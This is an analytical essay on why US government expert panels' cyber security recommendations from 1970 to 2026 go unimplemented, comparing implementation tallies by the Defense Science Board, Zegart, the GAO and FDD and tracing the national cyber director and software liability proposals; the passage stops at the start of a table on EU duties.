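# Why expert recommendations on cyber threats go unimplemented, and what this predicts for AI safety advice

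## Who gives the advice and who would have to act on it

Since 1970 the United States government has repeatedly asked panels of experts how to protect its computers, and the networks the rest of the country depends on, from intruders. These advisory panels, which may be called task forces, commissions, boards or committees, study a problem and recommend action but cannot order anyone to take it. Their reports look much alike.

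In OODA Loop's *From Solar Sunrise to Solar Winds* (2021), Michael Tanji, who spent nearly twenty years in US intelligence, compared US reports on cyber threats. He started with the October 1997 report of the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection and grouped its advice into nine themes: better policies, partnerships between government and business, information sharing, central coordination, new organizations, quicker adaptation to threats, legal reform, training, and more research. He found the same nine in a national plan of 2000, a national strategy of 2003, an infrastructure plan of 2006 and two documents of 2008. He called this "11 years of the same advice". The first new items he noticed came in 2010, when the White House added international norms and capacity building. The documents of the following decade mixed old advice with new, and attacks kept growing throughout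 the period he covered.

The comparison does not show that anyone ignored the commission. A theme like "more research" is never finished, so it could keep appearing in reports indefinitely. Four of the five later documents also came from the government, including the White House's 2003 strategy and the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 plan. An administration that copies a commission's themes into its own strategy has, in one sense, taken the advice.

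Some panels have made this complaint more sharply about their own recommendations. Duane Andrews, who chaired a Pentagon task force on information warfare for the Defense Science Board (1996), noted in his covering letter that the board's panels had made similar recommendations for three years running. In the National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002), the council's computer science board reviewed seven of its own reports, the oldest from 1991, and concluded that "not much has changed" in security as people practice it. Old problems can also persist because they are hard. In *The WARE Report (1970)*, the security researcher Valeros (2026) admired a 1970 diagram of computer threats that could pass for a recent one, and added that a problem isn't easy to solve just because people have long known about it.

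To find out whether anyone acted, one has to know whom each panel was advising and what that person could do about it.

### The kinds of panel

Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 advisory committees under the 1972 law that governs most such bodies. Statutes required 58 percent of them, and presidential directives required only 3 percent. Four kinds of panel matter for cyber security.

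The Defense Science Board was a standing body that advised the Secretary of Defense for decades. The department chose its members, and the board formed a task force whenever a senior official wanted a question studied. An under secretary requested Andrews's task force in a memorandum of October 1995. The board no longer exists because Secretary Pete Hegseth approved its merger with a sister board in January 2026 (War Department, 2026). The successor scheduled a closed three-day meeting for that May (Department of Defense, *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2026).

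Congress can also create standing boards. In 1987 it set up the National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, who had led the Pentagon's first study of computer security two decades before, chaired it from 1989. In 1991 the board wrote to executive branch officials about agencies that did not comply with the security rules of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office.

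President Clinton created the 1997 commission by an executive order published in July 1996 (White House, 1996). He picked a full-time chairman from outside government, and department heads nominated members. The order provided for ten members from federal agencies and ten from outside (Department of Commerce, 1997). Officials of the CIA, the FBI and the Treasury sat with people from AT&T, IBM and a California power company, so some of the agencies that would have to act on the advice had helped to write it. Under the order, the commission's reports went to a committee of cabinet-level officials that included the director of the budget office (White House, 1996). Like other presidential commissions, it was temporary, and it ceased to exist on October 13, 1997, the date on the letter that carried its report to the president.

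Congressional commissions are also temporary, but they report to Congress, and members of Congress appoint some or all of the commissioners. Congress has created more than 170 since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). Congress occasionally agrees to fast-track a commission's draft legislation, which is about as much influence as an advisory panel gets. Critics say that legislators use commissions to avoid hard decisions and that decision-makers mostly ignore the results. The main cyber example, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, had an unusual advantage because a sitting senator and a sitting representative chaired it.

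The National Academies are more independent of government. They are private, nonprofit bodies of scientists, engineers and physicians, and their operating arm, the National Research Council, chooses its own study committees even when an agency pays for the study. The Pentagon's research agency supported the Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), which has a notice at the front that this support does not imply official endorsement.

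None of these bodies can compel anyone to act. Under the 1972 law, federal officials make the final decision on a committee's recommendations, and Stuessy and Marchsteiner describe the advice as "strictly advisory in nature", although the president must give Congress a written response to a presidential panel's recommendations. The bodies lack this power because only Congress can pass a law or appropriate money, and only officers of the executive branch can direct an agency.

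Official auditors include the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress with a permanent staff, and the inspector general in each large department. Like commissions, they cannot force an agency to act. But they are still there years later, when a commission has usually disbanded, and they close a recommendation only on evidence of action. They also tend to measure agencies against duties the agencies already have. In March 2004, after a House committee had asked it to look at the computers that control power plants and pipelines, the GAO told the Department of Homeland Security to carry out responsibilities that the 2003 national strategy had already given it. The National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) records that episode.

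### The main panels, 1970 to 2020

- 1970: In the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), known as the Ware report, Ware's task force asked the Pentagon to lift its ban on computers that many users share, write interim security standards, name an agent to certify systems, and pay for research.
- 1991: In *Computers at Risk*, the National Research Council asked for a common set of security principles, products that vendors ship with the protections switched on, a repository of incidents, research money, and a new private foundation to run much of the program.
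- 1996: The Defense Science Board asked for more than 50 actions, starting with one accountable official for information warfare, at a cost of about $3 billion over five years.
- 1997: The commission, in the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection's *Critical Foundations* (1997), asked for clearing houses where each industry could share information, a system to warn of attacks, a council of chief executives and cabinet secretaries, and a policy office in the White House.
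- 2001: In the Defense Science Board's *Protecting the Homeland* (2001), another task force asked for one security design across all the Pentagon's linked networks, and a board under the deputy secretary to see it through.
- 2008: A commission that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, convened for the incoming president asked for a White House cyberspace office and for regulation in place of purely voluntary measures.
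- 2016: President Obama's Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity asked for stronger ways to prove identity online, 100,000 newly trained specialists by 2020, and security labels on connected devices.
- 2020: The Cyberspace Solarium Commission asked for a national cyber director whom the Senate would confirm, and for a stronger federal agency for civilian cyber defense.

The Pentagon task forces wrote for a department whose secretary can give orders. In 1996 Andrews's group studied the whole country's exposure but addressed its recommendations only to the Defense Department. The 1997 commission had no audience with that authority, because private companies own most of the pipelines, banks and telephone networks it was worried about.

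The panels also differed in whom they made responsible for carrying out their advice. The 1997 commissioners wrote in the summary of their report, the White House's *Critical Foundations Thinking Differently* (1997), that an effective recommendation must also say "who will do it". The 1996 task force had picked an existing official, the assistant secretary in charge of the Pentagon's command and communications systems. He was Emmett Paige Jr., who told a reporter he had read the briefing, according to Nextgov's *U.S. sitting duck, DOD panel predicts* (1996). The 1991 committee had assigned much of its program to a foundation that did not exist and that the committee thought would need the highest level of government support, ideally a charter from Congress. Several of the bodies or officials that the 1997 commission proposed to make responsible did not exist yet either. In such cases, the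 government has to act on the advice to create the responsible body or post before that body or official can carry out the rest.

### From a report to a result

Research funding is a useful recommendation to trace through the system because nearly every panel asked for it and almost everyone with a say has to act before it does any good. Ware's task force asked for a research program in 1970, as did the National Research Council in 1991. In 1997 Robert Marsh, the chairman of the presidential commission, called for $500 million for security research in the following year, according to Computerworld's *US government calls for cyberterrorism plan in wake of study*.

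Nobody is obliged to act on a report when it is delivered. It goes to the person who asked for it, and that person's staff circulate it. In *Findings of the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection*, commissioner Frederick Struble explained that the main agencies would review the 1997 report and that the president would receive their comments along with the report. The Commerce Department invited public comments.

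The next step is adoption, a formal decision to follow the advice by law, order or policy. A president can adopt some advice alone. The review of the 1997 report led to a presidential directive on infrastructure protection in May 1998, according to IT Law Wiki's *President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection*. A large research program needs Congress. In November 2002, with the Bush administration's support, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Research and Development Act, which called for a significant increase in federal spending and authorized money for the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law can't confidently be credited to the panels, because Congress passed it fourteen months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the National Research Council's account does not trace it to any panel's report.

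Implementation comes next, when someone has to supply the money and staff. An authorization only permits spending. To get the money, an agency has to request it, the budget office decides how much of the request goes into the president's budget, and Congress votes the funds in a separate appropriations act. Any of the three can shrink the program without repealing anything. For the 2002 act, Congress never appropriated as much as it had authorized. This recommendation would therefore count as a success if judged by whether it became law, but as a partial one at best if judged by its funding.

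The outcome, meaning the actual change in security, comes later and depends largely on people outside government. Researchers have to invent something useful, vendors have to build it into products, and companies have to buy those products and switch them on. In May 2004 the GAO found that organizations were not fully using even the security technology that already existed. Outcomes are also hard to measure. In 2002 the National Research Council noted that there were no widely accepted measures of security, so a manager could not tell how much protection a given sum would buy.

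Security can get worse even as officials implement recommendations, because attackers improve too. The 2001 Pentagon task force judged that the Defense Department understood the threat much better than it had in 1996, but that US vulnerabilities were greater. The Defense Science Board (2001) forwarded the task force's report with a memorandum relaying its finding that the department could not defend itself against an information attack by a sophisticated state. We cannot tell from such a finding whether officials had ignored the 1996 advice, followed it too slowly, or followed advice that was inadequate.

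Panels' recommendations may go unimplemented for several reasons. One is that the people who could fix the problem do not suffer most of the harm from leaving it alone, which economists call an externality. In 2002 the National Research Council observed that society often benefits more from better security than any individual firm does. Another explanation is problems within government, where the council's 1991 committee saw agencies fighting one another and civilian programs short of money. A third is that governments act only after a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm. In 1997 the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection was already warning against waiting for a disaster. Tanji raises the possibility that the advice itself is wrong, or that most organizations are too small to follow it. The gap between advice and action may also be smaller than the repeated recommendations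 suggest, since people who have checked whether agencies carried out past recommendations disagree widely, with some reporting that they carried out most of them and others almost none.

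## How much gets implemented, and why the counts disagree

Well-known counts of how many recommendations the government has fully carried out range from about one in ten to more than eight in ten. Both figures are probably about right for the recommendations they cover.

The low count comes from Amy Zegart, a political scientist who reviewed a decade of advice on reforming the intelligence agencies. The high count is the GAO's tally of what agencies do with its cyber security advice. Two other checks fall between them. The Defense Science Board checked in 2000 what had become of its 1996 report on information warfare, and the successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission publishes a yearly score for that commission's recommendations. Each of the four used a different test of success.

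### The Pentagon's traffic lights

The board's follow-up is the most informative of the four because it recorded the money as well as the paperwork. A new task force under Larry Wright, of the consulting firm Booz-Allen & Hamilton, met through the first half of 2000. In January Duane Andrews discussed his 1996 report with the task force. Katherine Burton, a Navy captain from the office responsible for carrying out the report's recommendations, briefed the members on their status.

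The Defense Science Board published the results in March 2001. The task force rated each of the 13 main recommendations green for substantial progress, yellow for some progress with much left to do, or red for inadequate progress with serious shortfalls. Most of the recommendations covered several actions.

| 1996 recommendation | Rating in 2001 | Money, or what else was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name one official accountable for information warfare | Green | Less than half the recommended funding |
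| 2. Organize for defense, with warning and operations centers and a team of test attackers | Yellow | About $2 million a year, against $50 million recommended |
| 3. Increase awareness | Yellow | About a tenth of the recommended funding |
| 4. Find out which infrastructure the military depends on and where it is weak | Red | About a tenth of the recommended funding |
| 5. Define threat levels and responses | Yellow | No figure; a revised manual was still pending |
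| 6. Assess readiness | Red | No figure; nobody enforced the new measures |
| 7. "Raise the bar" with cheap, high-payoff measures | Yellow | Up to $500 million more than the department had planned to spend |
| 8. Maintain a minimum set of essential information systems | Red | No significant funding, against $100 million a year recommended |
| 9. Focus research | Yellow | No figure; "substantial" extra money needed |
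| 10. Recruit and train staff | Yellow | Less than half the recommended funding |
| 11. Resolve the legal issues | Red | No figure; issues unresolved and significant |
| 12. Take part in protecting national infrastructure | Yellow | No figure; much still to identify |
| 13. Provide the resources | Red | "The money is not there" |

That makes one green, seven yellows and five reds. Wherever the task force compared spending with the 1996 request, the department had provided less than half the money, and for the organizational changes it had provided about 4 percent. The members also thought that telling the Army, Navy and Air Force to find the money in their existing budgets would not work.

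The only green rating went to a step that a secretary can take with a signature. On December 9, 1996, within weeks of the report, the Pentagon issued a directive making an assistant secretary responsible for information warfare. Getting control over other people's spending was harder. In 1998 the department set up a program to coordinate security work across the services, but its staff had no real authority to direct the services and no say over their budgets. The program was also short of people and money.

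In an appendix, the task force reviewed the 1996 advice in more detail, in about 70 lines. It described one requirement, liaison between the new computer defense unit and other operations centers, as completed. One item was no longer necessary. Five had been overtaken by events, mainly because President Clinton's 1998 directive on infrastructure had already settled who would do what. The task force could not establish the status of one item, a set of simulations to show what an attack would do. It noted a shortfall beside all but 13 of the lines, and work on several of those 13 had only just started.

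The details help explain why so much ended up yellow. The 1996 group had wanted a "red team", a group of friendly attackers who would test the department's networks and answer directly to the secretary. By 2001 the services and some agencies had their own teams, and the department had written a manual for them. But no directive required anyone to follow the manual, people often ignored it, and no team answered to the secretary. The Joint Chiefs also issued a standard readiness checklist in May 2000, but using it was optional and few people in the military departments knew about it.

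Some advice stalled because nobody knew how to follow it. The board had asked for a broad assessment of how vulnerable military and national networks were. The Pentagon's office for such studies tried several times in five years, but it could only collect anecdotes. It had no meaningful way to measure vulnerability, so it turned to developing measures instead. The task force correctly recorded the assessment as "not yet accomplished", even though the office had tried to follow the advice.

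Each color also reflects both how much the department had done and how much it still needed to do. The task force explained the red for infrastructure by citing both thin funding and the growth in dependencies and vulnerabilities since 1996. The department could therefore have done exactly what the 1996 report recommended and still received a yellow.

The implementation rate in this table depends on how much progress counts. The Pentagon had made at least some progress on eight of 13 recommendations (62 percent) and substantial progress on one (8 percent). If only full implementation counts, the rate may well be zero, since even the official with the green rating had less than half the money.

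The task force's own architecture panel was more positive. After 52 briefings, it concluded that the department had made "significant progress" on the 1996 advice, though critical issues remained (Defense Science Board, *Defensive Information Operations*, 2001). The panel looked mainly at the recommendations on network design, so the two verdicts do not strictly contradict each other. Still, the panel's summary alone gives a much better impression of the Pentagon than the table alone.

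Each of these judges had a stake in the assessment. The board was assessing the response to its own advice, and in the same report it asked the department to double planned spending on security research and on digital identity keys, so it had reason to stress the shortfalls. The office in charge of the work, which supplied some of the board's information, had an incentive to emphasize progress.

The task force's legal panel ran into this problem with the National Infrastructure Protection Center, which the government had set up inside the FBI to collect and share reports of network attacks. The 1997 presidential commission had wanted roughly this kind of warning system. According to the Defense Science Board, the FBI supplied 82 of the center's 103 staff, the Secret Service had withdrawn its people, and the National Security Council had not received timely information about attacks under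 investigation. The panel sent its draft conclusions to the center, where officials disagreed "strongly, sometimes stridently" and said they had found ways to share virtually every useful piece of information. A tracking study would record a working warning system if it relied on the center's account, but a new office that did not yet do its job if it relied on the panel's.

### Large reforms and small repairs

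Zegart's figures, from her book *Spying Blind* (2007), are much bleaker than the board's. She took a dozen unclassified studies from 1991 to 2001, by commissions, government bodies and think tanks, and sorted their 340 recommendations about the CIA, the FBI and the other intelligence agencies by what had happened before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nobody had acted on 268 of them (79 percent), and the government had fully implemented 35 (10 percent). The remaining 37 belonged in neither group.

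This is a strict way to code recommendations. Partial implementation does not count as a success, and every recommendation has the same deadline, so those made in 2001 had less than nine months to take effect. If several studies proposed the same change and it was not made, the count can also record that failure several times. But these features cannot explain most of the gap between Zegart's result and the GAO's. Even if all 37 leftover cases were counted as successes, her rate would rise only to 21 percent.

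The bigger difference is what the two sets of recommendations asked for. Many of Zegart's would have moved power or money from one agency to another, which she argues agencies and Congress are structured to resist. By contrast, GAO auditors usually ask one agency to do one specific thing.

The GAO's own figures vary a good deal depending on which recommendations it includes:

- Agencies have implemented about 84 percent of the more than 4,000 cyber security recommendations it has made since 2010.
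- Of the 1,610 that it made in public reports, agencies had implemented 1,043 by May 2024, which is 65 percent.
- Of 335 public recommendations on national strategy and oversight, agencies had implemented 145 by December 2022, which is 43 percent.

Much of the gap between the first two figures comes from unpublished reports. When GAO specialists test an agency's systems, they put the details of the weaknesses in restricted reports because publishing them would help attackers. The advice in those reports tends to be narrow, such as installing a missing patch or removing an unused account. If the first two counts refer to about the same date, subtraction suggests that agencies have implemented roughly 95 percent or more of the unpublished recommendations.

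The strategy recommendations are at the other extreme. A system administrator can install a patch in an afternoon, but a national strategy with clear goals, budgets and performance measures needs the White House and many agencies to agree, and to keep working on it after the people who agreed have left. If we exclude the strategy recommendations from the public total, the rate for the rest is about 70 percent, though this is approximate because the two counts are 17 months apart.

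All of these figures depend partly on the age of the recommendations. Each total includes recent GAO recommendations that agencies may still have been working on. When an auditor issues a lot of new advice in one year, its implementation rate will fall for a while, even if agencies work as fast as before.

The GAO also has a reason to recommend things that agencies can do, because it judges its own performance partly by the share of its recommendations that agencies implement within four years. A commission that disbands when it delivers its report does not have this incentive. Feasible advice is often good advice, but a high implementation rate reflects how the GAO chooses its recommendations as well as how agencies respond.

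The 43 percent figure is a better guide than the 84 percent figure to what happens to panel advice, because panels mostly ask for strategies, new offices and oversight. They rarely ask an agency for a specific fix, such as deleting a particular account.

### When a passed law counts as success

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, houses the project that took over from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) gives the status of the commission's original 82 recommendations. The definitions it uses are easy to overlook but important.

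| Status | What puts a recommendation there | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | Congress has passed it in a law, the president has issued an order, or someone has taken other definitive action | 48% | 35% |
| Nearing or partial implementation | It is in a bill or order with a clear path to approval, or partly in law or policy | 32% | 34% |
| On track | Someone is considering it for a bill, order or policy, or there are signs of progress | 12% | 17% |
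| Limited, delayed or facing significant barriers | No bill or known policy action, or no movement expected unless a crisis spurs it | 8% | 14% |

The last row combines two of FDD's five categories, and its percentages are what remains after the other three.

The top category measures adoption, so a recommendation can reach it on the day the president signs a bill. The second category can include bills that have not passed. The first three categories add up to 92 percent for 2024, but that total is inflated because a recommendation qualifies for the third if somebody is just considering it.

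Under FDD's definition, at least six of the 13 headings on the Pentagon's 1996 list would count as implemented, because the Defense Science Board named a directive, memorandum or instruction that the department had issued for each, or an organization that it had created. Six of 13 is 46 percent, close to the Solarium commission's 48 percent at a similar age. The board itself had rated one of the 13 green. The six include readiness, which the task force had marked red because nobody enforced the instruction. This comparison is generous to the Pentagon, since each heading covered several actions and a single document often dealt with only some of them. But it suggests that much of the apparent difference between the two panels' success comes from how people counted.

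The share of FDD's 82 recommendations that it counted as fully implemented fell from 48 to 35 percent in a year, or from about 39 recommendations to about 29. FDD reported that nearly a quarter of the recommendations it had counted as fully implemented lost that status, the first substantial reversal in its series. Those losses account for almost the whole drop, so hardly any other recommendations can have become fully implemented during the year.

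FDD blamed several decisions by the Trump administration. The administration made steep cuts to the staff and budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which leads civilian cyber defense and which the commission had wanted to strengthen. A reorganization at the State Department scattered the experts of its cyber bureau, which Congress had written into law in 2022. The administration also abolished a council that had given companies a legal framework for sharing information with the government for nearly two decades. Companies then scaled back their contacts with the government because they worried that sensitive data could become public.

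These downgrades are odd, because cutting an agency's staff does not repeal a law. Under the letter of FDD's definition, a recommendation that Congress enacted in 2021 is still implemented after the people carrying it out have gone. Some of the downgraded recommendations may have been orders or bodies that the administration abolished. For the others, the assessors must have considered whether the law still had any effect. That is a better test, but if they applied it more strictly in 2025 than in 2024, the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing and the true decline is hard to know.

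FDD also has a stake in the result. The commission's former chairman, Senator Angus King, and its former executive director, Mark Montgomery, signed the summary, which asks the administration and Congress to restore what they cut. FDD does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the decline has continued.

A count can also be made too early to include a success. In June 2001 the Defense Science Board published recommendations for changing the law on tracing hackers. Investigators who followed an intruder from one computer to the next often needed a new court order in each jurisdiction, and the legal panel wanted a single order that would work nationwide. It also wanted the law to stop protecting the privacy of people who break into a network, and to let prosecutors share grand jury material with national security officials. The USA PATRIOT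 Act, which Congress passed that October, contained versions of all three changes. The legal issues had been rated red in March, but by the end of the year an assessor would have had to give them a better rating, even though the advice had hardly had time to persuade anyone.

### Ten recommendations and several rates

An invented example shows how the definition changes the rate. Suppose a panel gives a government department ten recommendations, which would cost $100 million a year in total, and someone checks on them after five years.

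| Recommendation | Yearly cost | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name an official responsible for security | $1 million | The secretary signed the order, and the official is at work |
| 2. Rewrite the security policy | None | The new policy is in force |
| 3. Create a training course | $1 million | All staff take it |
| 4. Require administrators to use a second login step | $3 million | Every system has it, and fewer intruders get in with stolen passwords |
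| 5. Open an office to share warnings with companies | $5 million | It opened in the second year and closed in the fourth, after a budget cut |
| 6. Run test attacks on every major system | $10 million | The secretary ordered the tests, but the testers reach only half the systems |
| 7. Start a research program | $50 million | Congress authorized it and then provided a tenth of the money |
| 8. Replace outdated systems | $30 million | The department approved a plan but never funded it |
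| 9. Require vendors to report flaws | None | A bill is waiting in committee |
| 10. Give the official control of security budgets | None | Nothing has happened |

The department and Congress have responded to nine of the ten recommendations, so the rate is 90 percent if any sign of movement counts. It is 80 percent if a law, order or approved plan is enough, which is roughly the standard for FDD's top category. The rate is 50 percent if the department must have carried out a recommendation in full at some point, with the staff and money it needed. It drops to 40 percent if the department must still be doing so, because the office in the fifth row has closed. Only the new login step has clearly made the department more secure, so a rate that measured outcomes would be 10 percent.

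The five recommendations that the department fully carried out at some point are half of the total by number, but they would cost $10 million of the $100 million, or 10 percent. The Pentagon's 1996 list is similar, with visible activity under most headings but only a small fraction of the money under several of them.

The panel can also change the rate by how it writes its list. If it had listed the second login step separately for each of 11 systems, it would have made 20 recommendations, and the department would have fully carried out 15 of them. The rate would have risen from 50 to 75 percent with no extra work. Something like this probably happens in the GAO's total, where a single inspection of one agency's computers can produce dozens of small items.

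### Is the gap overstated?

People who complain about ignored advice have arguably exaggerated, since agencies do most of what auditors ask. The repairs recommended in restricted reports are small, but intruders often get in through that kind of weakness, so a government that fixes nearly all of the ones its auditors find is doing something useful.

Panels have also had some large successes. In the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2021, Congress created the office of national cyber director that the Solarium commission had proposed in March 2020. The Defense Science Board had made a similar recommendation in 2001, when it told the Secretary of Defense to propose a national coordinator for defending information systems. Anyone who checked on that recommendation in 2005 or 2010 might have called it a failure, although something close to it exists today.

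Counting recommendations can also miss a panel's influence on how people think. In the 1990s the board described a single information network that would connect all of the military's sensors, weapons and commanders. In 2001 the task force said that many of the Pentagon's network projects were based on this vision. It also recalled that some readers had thought the 1996 report unrealistic, but said that most people now accepted that the threat was real. An official who has adopted a panel's view of a problem may act on it for years without consulting its recommendations.

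Vendors improved too. In 1991 the National Research Council's committee asked them to ship products with protections switched on, and in 2004 Microsoft released a Windows XP update that turned on the built-in firewall by default. No government tracking study would have counted that as a success for the committee.

Finally, some advice deserved to go unimplemented. The 1996 task force suggested that the Pentagon consider creating an under secretary for information. The department instead made an existing assistant secretary its chief information officer, and by 2001 the proposed post no longer seemed necessary, so it would be unfair to count the suggestion as neglected.

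The case is strongest as evidence against the claim that officials shelve panel reports. It is weaker evidence that they carry out the important advice, because easy items account for so much of the high rates. The same problem arises outside cyber security. Institut Montaigne (2026), a French think tank, tracked 567 recommendations from Mario Draghi's report on the European economy and found that the European Union had implemented 30 percent of them by May 2026. Most of these were less cumbersome actions that the European Commission could lead itself. The remaining recommendations are likely to be harder, so the 30 percent implemented in under two years is a poor guide to how quickly the next 30 percent will follow.

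The national cyber director is also a less complete success than it appears. FDD found that the office was good at bringing agencies together and shaping strategy but still lacked the authority to enforce decisions across the government. It could review agencies' budget requests but could not make them spend in line with a common plan. The board had found nearly the same problem in 2001 with the Pentagon's own coordination program, where the government had also created a coordinator but left the budgets with the agencies.

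The claim about slow influence is the hardest to test, because officials who come to agree with a panel may have done so for other reasons. The Pentagon made its first serious list of essential computer systems while preparing for the year 2000 date problem, and the task force counted that list as a starting point for one of the 1996 recommendations. It credited much of the growth in awareness to a deputy secretary who cared about the subject and to Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which government hackers attacked the military's own networks. The 1996 report may have made people more receptive to both, but nobody has shown that it did. If panels get credit for every later change in the direction they recommended, the claim that they have influence is impossible to disprove.

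Delay also matters, even when the advice is eventually followed. Thirteen years passed between the 1991 committee's request and the Windows firewall update, and in those years millions of computers went online without that protection. In a final tally, this would count the same as a change that vendors had made in 1992.

The common complaint that decades of advice went unimplemented is therefore wrong about small repairs and about many of the new offices and policies that panels have proposed. It is much closer to the truth about advice that requires a lot of new money or requires an agency to give up control of its own budget.

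## Three recommendations followed from first proposal to today

A tally records each recommendation's status on a single date, so it can't show how an idea fares as successive panels take it up. Three ideas have long enough histories to follow in detail: putting one official in charge of cyber defense, making software companies liable for insecure products, and requiring companies to report attacks to the government. By early December 2026, the United States had such an official, though with limited powers, and a reporting law that did not yet bind most companies. It apparently still had no general software liability law, while the European Union's was due to start applying four days later.

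### One official in charge

*Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Information Warfare-Defense* (Andrews, 1996) called for a single accountable official because nobody was clearly responsible for electronic defense. According to the report, this slowed work on remedies and limited how the country could respond to an attack.

The assistant secretary who got the job was accountable only for the Pentagon. Andrews pointed out that commercial companies carried the vast majority of the military's telecommunications, and that federal, state and local agencies shared the work of regulating those companies. An official accountable for the whole problem would have to rank above the departments, and in 1997 the presidential commission recommended a policy office in the White House.

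President Clinton's 1998 directive on infrastructure created a national coordinator. Richard Clarke, of the National Security Council staff, took the job while also handling counterterrorism. He could comment on agencies' security budgets but could not change them. In October 2001 President Bush made him a special adviser on cyberspace, with a board of senior officials from across the government. Clarke resigned early in 2003, and Bush abolished the board that February. Much of the work went to the new Department of Homeland Security, where the official in charge of it ranked well below the secretary. The department announced a more senior post in July 2005 but did not fill it until September 2006.

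The 2008 think tank commission again asked for a White House office, and in May 2009 President Obama promised a coordinator. This time the resistance came from inside the White House, where economic advisers reportedly worried that a powerful security official would burden business. Obama placed the coordinator on both the national security and the economic staffs, and he needed seven months to find someone to take the job. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, abolished the position. The official explanation was that two senior directors on his staff already did the work and that removing a layer would speed up decisions.

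By then presidents had created some version of the post three times, and successors had dropped it twice. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission therefore proposed in March 2020 to write it into law and have the Senate confirm the director. Four commissioners were members of Congress and could push the proposal themselves, which they needed to do because the Senate's version of that year's defense bill required only a study of the idea. The final bill created the office. Trump vetoed the bill over other provisions, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

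Chris Inglis, another of the Solarium commissioners, became the first director that July and had almost no money. Congress provided the office's first $21 million in an infrastructure law in November.

The director is the president's principal adviser on cyber security policy, but other agencies still run most of the defense. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian networks, the FBI investigates intrusions, and the Pentagon protects its own systems. The director lacks power over spending and over other agencies' decisions. FDD found that the director also has no mandate to reconcile the conflicting security rules that different agencies impose on companies running critical infrastructure. It wanted President Trump to grant that mandate by executive order. It also wanted the office to lead a rewrite of the government's plan for responding to major incidents,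 which predates the office.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the office weak. Department heads answer for their own systems, and they would get the blame for the choices of a director who could redirect their security money. The White House budget office already reviews spending, so a second reviewer with a veto might slow everything down. But if Congress accepts that case, it will have created only a chief adviser, and nobody will be accountable in the way Andrews meant.

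Sean Cairncross, whom the Senate had confirmed the year before, left the post in November 2026, and it was unclear who would hold it for long. According to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, the president's chief of staff had reportedly pushed for his departure, arguing that he lacked the credentials. Officials were then dealing with a nationwide halt to flights, a worldwide Outlook failure and trouble on the National Security Agency's classified network, though they saw no sign of a coordinated attack. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director. Her old job descends from the assistant secretary's post that took on information warfare in 1996.

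Kirsten Davies was acting national cyber director for only a few days. Trump decided to nominate her as permanent director, and the same person cannot be both the nominee and the acting director. Starks (2026), in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*, reported on November 23 that the temporary job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also chairs the White House task force on artificial intelligence. The accountable official therefore has two other large jobs for now. CISA was also waiting for a permanent director, and several senators had placed holds on the nominee for that post.

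### Liability for insecure software

In 2002 the National Research Council told policymakers to "consider legislative responses" to the market's failure to reward security. One of its "possible options" was to make software vendors, and the organizations that run computer systems, more exposed to lawsuits after a breach. The passage cites the council's own 1991 report, so the idea may be at least eleven years older than the usual starting date. The recommendation was very mild, since Congress could have followed it by holding one hearing and passing no law.

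The council was thinking about careless operators as well as careless vendors. Attackers often hijack thousands of poorly protected computers and use them to flood someone else's website with traffic. The computers' owners faced "zero liability" for the damage, and the council thought they would spend more on protection if they were liable.

American law protects software companies from liability in several ways. Their license terms usually disclaim responsibility for losses or cap it at a small sum. Courts are reluctant to let a customer sue for carelessness when the only harm is financial, and a vendor can argue that the criminal who broke in caused the damage. In 1999 Congress also limited lawsuits over computer failures caused by the year 2000 date problem.

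The Delta Air Lines case illustrates the sums involved, although it began with an accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Lawyers for CrowdStrike replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let much of Delta's lawsuit go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

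In 2020 the Solarium Commission made a more definite proposal. It asked Congress to make the company that sells the finished product liable for damage when attackers exploit a known flaw that the company had not patched. Companies would have had to fix known flaws reasonably promptly, but their software would not have had to be perfect.

The Biden administration went further in its national cybersecurity strategy of March 2023. It promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and hold makers of software for high-risk uses to a higher standard of care. A "safe harbor" would protect companies that followed approved development practices. The first step in the implementation plan was a legal symposium, and no liability law followed.

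Software companies and their trade associations object that every large program contains flaws, and that a judge looking back after an attack can easily mistake an ordinary flaw for negligence. They also argue that lawsuits could fall hardest on small firms and on volunteers who write free software, and that many breaches happen because a customer never installed an available patch. The Solarium Commission's focus on known, unpatched flaws answers the first objection fairly well. A safe harbor would help with the others, but someone would have to decide which practices earn protection, and companies might then do only those.

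Federal policy has since moved away from even a weaker form of accountability. In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to check security claims from companies that sell software to the government, and encouraged them to refer false ones to the Justice Department. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general software liability law.

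The European Union addresses the problem with two laws, both adopted in October 2024. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the makers of most products that contain software or connect to a network. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people who have been harmed claim compensation and explicitly treats software as a product. Most of the important duties had not begun by December 5, 2026.

| European duty | Starts | In force on December 5, 2026? |
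|---|---|---|
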